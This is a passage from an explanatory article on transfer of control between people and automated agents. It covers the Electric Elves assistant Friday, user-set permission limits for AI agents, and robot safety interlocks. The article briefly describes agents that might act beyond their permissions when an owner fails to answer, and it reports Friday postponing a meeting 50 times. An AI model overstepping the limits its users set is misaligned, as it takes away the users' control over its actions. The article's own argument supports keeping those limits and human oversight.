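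The machine could use a time limit, as in Electric Elves, and take over if the human doesn't respond to its request within a set time. This would help someone who has fainted. But a skilled operator who is concentrating on a difficult manoeuvre may not respond either, and could lose control to the machine partway through. The machine would need other evidence that the person had stopped coping, such as an imminent collision that they were doing nothing to avoid.

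Designers can look for this kind of gap before they build anything. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, start with a psychological simulation of a person and reduce it to a simpler model. Software then treats the shared task as a game and checks whether the automation can keep the system safe whatever the modelled human does. If it can't, the designers either improve the human model or give the automation more actions, such as emergency braking in addition to an alert. The guarantee covers only behaviour in the model, so if the modelled driver always reacts eventually, the check would not show what happens when a real driver doesn't react. The team has tried the method on a simplified driving task.

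### Permissions and preset limits for AI agents

Today's AI assistants can do much more than Friday could, because they have access to people's email, calendars and other services. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that these assistants raise the same questions again. An agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, and some of its actions may already be under way while it waits for a reply. The researchers recommend building on transfer-of-control strategies and cite the work on Electric Elves. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of its own.

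They point out that asking the user for approval more often is not always safer. Repeated requests become a burden, and handing a decision to someone achieves little if they lack the time, background or expertise to make it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem.

Mirsky and colleagues want agents to take account of whether an action can be undone, what they have permission to do and whether the person is available. In their example, an assistant might reschedule a routine appointment on its own but not cancel an important meeting.

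Under the waiting-time formula, an agent could wait less if its owner can easily undo a mistake, because the agent's own decision is then worth more. In the example above, raising that value from 4 to 9 cuts the wait at the desk from 17 minutes to 8. Scerri and colleagues suggested in 2002 that an agent could make a reversible decision and let the owner reverse it later. This works only if the owner notices in time, and an owner too busy to answer the agent's question may also be too busy to read the message about what it did.

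An agent's permissions don't depend on how much a decision is worth. Mirsky and colleagues hold that users should be able to limit what an agent does without specifying every action, and that the agent should respect those limits even as it gains autonomy. So if an agent has no permission to cancel a meeting, it should not gain that permission because the user hasn't answered its request, however harmful the wait becomes.

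Electric Elves already let users limit what its software agent, Friday, could do. Some users banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and in certain situations some allowed it only to ask them. The software ruled out the forbidden actions first and then chose the best remaining one. It also avoided earlier steps that could lead to a forbidden situation. Together, ten limits from different users ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations.

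A limit can also leave colleagues waiting in the meeting room again. Users banned Friday from acting alone when they were sure they would be there to answer. If such a user is called away, Friday can only keep asking. A safer limit would also specify what the agent may do if nobody answers, such as postponing the meeting once. The user would then make that decision in advance, as an Aegis captain does, but with far less at stake.

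### Robots that cannot wait for an answer

A robot's user may be watching closely and still be too slow. If a robot arm is 30 centimetres from someone's head and moving towards it at one metre per second, the user has about 0.3 seconds to stop it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that also proposes a framework for robot safety, would have automatic protection inside the robot handle dangers like this. People would make the decisions that need judgement and leave enough time for it, such as whether a task is authorised or how to recover after a failure.

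A robot's force limits and collision response should be separate from the AI model that plans its work. The model may choose what the robot picks up, but it should not be able to override these protections. They should also keep working if the robot loses its network connection, because a braking command from a remote computer may arrive too late.

Stopping is sometimes unsafe. A robot arm on a bench can usually freeze safely, but a walking robot may fall over, and a robot carrying a person or a hot object may have to put it down first. Designers therefore need to choose a safe response for each task beforehand, because nobody will have time to do so during the emergency.

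When there is time to involve a person, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling them what the robot is doing, what danger it has detected, what they can do about it and how long they have. The robot should also confirm that the person has taken control, as in HAVEit's interlocked transitions.

After an automatic stop, the robot should resume only once the problem is solved and an authorized person has allowed it to continue. The framework also limits how many times a robot may try to recover by itself, since each attempt can cause further wear, delay or collisions. Friday's 50 postponements were a harmless example of repeating an action too many times.
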